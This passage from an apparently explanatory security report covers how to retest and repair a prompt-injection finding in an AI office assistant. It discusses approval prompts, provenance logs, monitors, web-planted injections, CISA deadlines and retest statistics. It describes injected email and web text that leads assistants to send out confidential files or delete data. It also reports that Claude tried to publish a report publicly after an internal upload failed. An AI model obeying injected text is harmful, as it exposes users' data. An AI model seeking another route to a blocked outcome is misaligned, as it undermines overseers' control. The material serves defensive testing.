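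For the office assistant, approval suits requests that a strict rule on recipients would block, such as "reply to everyone who wrote to me today". The approval prompt should quote the user's request, list the recipients and attachments, and show where each attachment came from. The software should take these details from the actual tool call, because a hijacked model could describe the message misleadingly. According to the *Singapore Consensus*, Google DeepMind expects attackers to deliberately tire reviewers or show them harmless-looking summaries.

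A refusal has to block the outcome as well as the individual tool call. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) raises the question of what "deny" means if an agent can find another way to reach the same result. In one case inside Anthropic, Claude failed to upload a report to an internal drive and then tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site. Auto mode blocked the attempt to publish.

Companies should also check whether their reviewers are still paying attention. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) proposes tracking whether people disagree with the agent less often as they tire. Fewer disagreements could also mean the agent has improved, so a company might occasionally insert a harmless test prompt, as Anthropic did in its experiment.

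### The Agent Control Standard

Approvals and access rules both need software that can stop an agent before it acts. In September 2026 OWASP announced that it had received the Agent Control Standard as a donation. OWASP says the standard extends its guidance "toward practical runtime enforcement", meaning checks that software applies while the agent is running.

The announcement doesn't list those checks or include usage figures. The chief executive of WitnessAI, a new OWASP sponsor, calls the standard an important step, but this endorsement isn't evidence that it stops attacks. A customer whose vendor claims to follow the standard should still ask to see the product refuse a forbidden tool call.

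### What the log has to contain

To reconstruct a finding, an investigator needs a record of what the software did, since the agent's own account could be wrong. Hossain and colleagues record each event in five parts:

```
event = (operation, actual arguments, resources, observed effects, provenance)
```

Provenance means where the data came from. For the theft in finding A, the record would look like this:

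| Part | Entry |
|---|---|
| Operation | `send_email` |
| Actual arguments | The outside address, the text and the attachment |
| Resources | The user's mailbox and the confidential file |
| Observed effects | The mail server accepted the message |
| Provenance | The attachment came from an earlier `search_files` call, and a stranger's email was in the context |

Their monitor also keeps a family tree for every file. If an agent reads files z₁ to zₖ and then writes a new file z′, the monitor assumes that z′ descends from all of them:

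```
ancestors(z′) ⊇ ancestors(z₁) ∪ … ∪ ancestors(zₖ)
```

This links `report.csv` to the raw invoices, whatever the agent calls the file, but it can also mark a file as sensitive even when the agent copied nothing sensitive into it. If part of the history is missing, the monitor returns "unknown" instead of treating the action as safe. The monitor detected 107 of 120 violations (89.2%), and using it to block actions reduced one agent's rate of harmful effects from 43.3% to 5.0%.

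The log should contain the model version and system prompt, which anyone reproducing the failure needs, as well as the full context, the source of each part of it, and the version of the access policy. If a person approved the action, the log should include exactly what that person saw. It should also include refused calls, because once the company has fixed finding A, a refused `send_email` call may be the only sign that a stranger's email manipulated the model.

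A log this complete will contain confidential material, which makes the log itself a target. The company can reduce that risk by storing a file's identifier and a digest of its contents instead of another copy of the file.

### Injected instructions on the open web

A log shows how often attacks reach one company's assistant, while Google's *AI threats in the wild* (2026) measures how often people plant injections on public websites. Google searched Common Crawl, an archive that saves 2 to 3 billion web pages a month, for phrases such as "if you are an AI". It then used Gemini to assess the purpose of each match and whether it looked out of place on the page, and people checked the results.

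Most of the initial matches were harmless, often articles about prompt injection. The actual injections included pranks, attempts to make assistants recommend a business, and a trap that sent AI readers to a page that never finished loading. Google counted an injection as malicious if it tried to steal data or cause destruction, such as by deleting a user's files. Malicious injections grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026.

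Google gives no absolute numbers, so the rise could be from 25 pages to 33 or from 25,000 to 33,000. It also doesn't mention adjusting for the size of each monthly archive, which varies. The search missed injections with unusual wording, and it didn't cover most social media or any email. The attack in finding A arrives by email.

Google did not test whether the injections worked. It considered the file-deletion commands unlikely to succeed and found little use of the data-theft prompts researchers published in 2025. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* reports that the security company Forcepoint didn't find sophisticated, coordinated campaigns either. Forcepoint did find the same templates on several websites, which suggests that some attackers share tools. The 32% figure therefore shows growing interest in these attacks but doesn't measure how often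 they succeed.

### Repair deadlines

CISA's *BOD 26-04* (2026), issued on 10 June, is a directive on how quickly US federal civilian agencies must repair vulnerabilities. CISA bases the priority of each repair on four questions:

- Is the affected system exposed to the public?
- Is the flaw in CISA's Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) catalogue?
- Can attackers automate the attack?
- How much control does a successful attacker gain?

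Tenable, which sells vulnerability-management software, counts 16 tiers in the resulting scheme, with a three-day deadline for fixing the most dangerous flaws. According to SecurityWeek, that deadline applies when a flaw listed in the KEV catalogue affects a publicly exposed system and attackers can either automate the attack or gain total control. In some cases, agencies must also check whether anyone broke in before the repair.

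*Policy Pulse* (2026), a newsletter from the disclosure project disclose.io, calculated the deadlines for 11 flaws that CISA added to the catalogue in late August. Agencies had three days to fix six of them and 14 days to fix the other five. The four questions don't cover the CVSS score, so finding A's score of 9.3 wouldn't determine its deadline.

CISA's guidance of 25 August, as quoted in *Policy Pulse*, only partly covers findings without a CVE identifier. It acknowledges that "the CVE program is not a comprehensive list of cybersecurity vulnerabilities" and says that agencies should still repair flaws in web applications that don't qualify for an identifier. It also mentions exploitable configurations of login and identity systems. But the quoted passage sets no deadline for repairs, and the KEV catalogue lists flaws by CVE identifier. An agency that built the office assistant for its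 own staff would therefore have official support for repairing finding A, but would probably have to set its own deadline.

The directive doesn't bind private companies. *CISA Directive Highlights Risk-Based Vulnerability Management* (2026), a legal alert, explains that CISA has told agencies to review their contracts with suppliers. FedRAMP (2026), the government programme that authorises cloud services for federal use, is making its matching rules mandatory by 7 December 2026.

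Without a binding deadline, a repair can take much longer. *Policy Pulse* reports that the security company Adversa AI told xAI on 3 June 2026 about a data-theft attack. xAI acknowledged the report, but Adversa had received no reply to two further messages when it published the attack on 20 August. GitLab took almost eleven months to patch the private-issue leak.

Individual cases like these don't show how many AI findings get repaired or how long a repair usually takes. A company can measure both for its own products, but it should include findings that are still open. If it has repaired six findings in ten days each and left four open for 200 days, an average repair time of ten days would be misleading. A finding should count as repaired only after the fix has passed a retest.

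### How many runs a retest needs

The attack in finding A worked in 12 of 50 runs, so a single failed attempt after the repair would prove almost nothing. If the attack's true success rate is p, the chance that it fails in all n independent runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5% gives the highest rate that is still plausible at 95% confidence:

```
p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n
```

| Runs, all without a success | Highest plausible rate |
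|---|---|
| 50 | 5.8% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

Zero successes in 50 runs is very strong evidence that the attack's success rate has fallen, because at the old rate of 24% this result would occur in about one in a million such retests. It is weak evidence that the attack has stopped working, because the rate could still be 6%, and an attacker who can send many emails would soon succeed at that rate.

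Partial improvements are harder to confirm. If the count fell from 12 in 50 runs to 6 in 50 after retraining, a difference at least that large would arise by chance about one time in five even if retraining had no effect. The red team would need about 160 runs each before and after the change to have an 80% chance of detecting a real fall from 24% to 12%.

### What to retest

A reasonable plan for finding A combines four tests. The run counts are suggestions, and a company with more at stake should use more runs.

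| Test | Runs | Result needed |
|---|---|---|
| The original email, with the whole system running | 300 | The file never leaves the company |
| 30 variants of the attack | 10 each | The file never leaves by any route |
| Forbidden tool calls sent directly to the software | 1 for each case | The software refuses every call |
| Ordinary office tasks | 100 before and 100 after the repair | The assistant completes about as many as before |

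The variants are necessary because 300 runs of one email test the system only against that email. The variants should differ in wording, language, where the text enters the system and how the data leaves it.

Repeated runs of the same variant provide less evidence than the same number of independent attempts. Trajectory Labs, which Anthropic commissioned to test auto mode, ran 72 injection scenarios ten times each and recorded no successful attacks against Claude Opus 5. If all 720 attempts were independent, the highest plausible success rate would be about 0.4%. But if the ten attempts in each scenario always had the same result, the test would amount to 72 observations, and up to about 4% of similar scenarios could still be vulnerable. The test also shows little about how much protection auto mode added, because without it only 0.09% of attacks succeeded on average against Anthropic's latest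 models.

The red team should withhold some attack variants from the people making the repair, who might otherwise fix only the examples they have seen. When Apollo Research, an AI safety company, tested auto mode, it gave Anthropic one set of successful attacks and withheld another. After Anthropic improved the classifier, it caught about half of the attacks it had previously missed but missed about 2% of those it had previously caught. The red team should therefore rerun old attacks as well as new ones.

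The direct test assumes that the attacker has fooled the model. The red team sends the `send_email` request itself, from a session that already contains a stranger's email and a confidential file. Each case needs only one run, but the red team has to think of enough cases:

- the outside address is in the blind-copy field
- the confidential text is in the message body instead of an attachment
- the assistant has copied the file under a new name
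- a colleague has forwarded the stranger's email
- the recipient changes after the user has approved the message

A success in any of these cases is a bug that developers can find and fix, whatever the model does.

The ordinary tasks should include those the repair is most likely to break. By the same statistics, a repair that blocks none of 100 legitimate tasks could still block up to about 3% of such tasks in general. Even small rates add up in daily use. A control that wrongly refuses 0.4% of legitimate calls, as Anthropic's classifiers did, would refuse 40 in every 10,000.

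The company can run the direct tests automatically every time it changes the software. It should repeat the full runs whenever the vendor updates the model or the assistant gains a new tool or data source.
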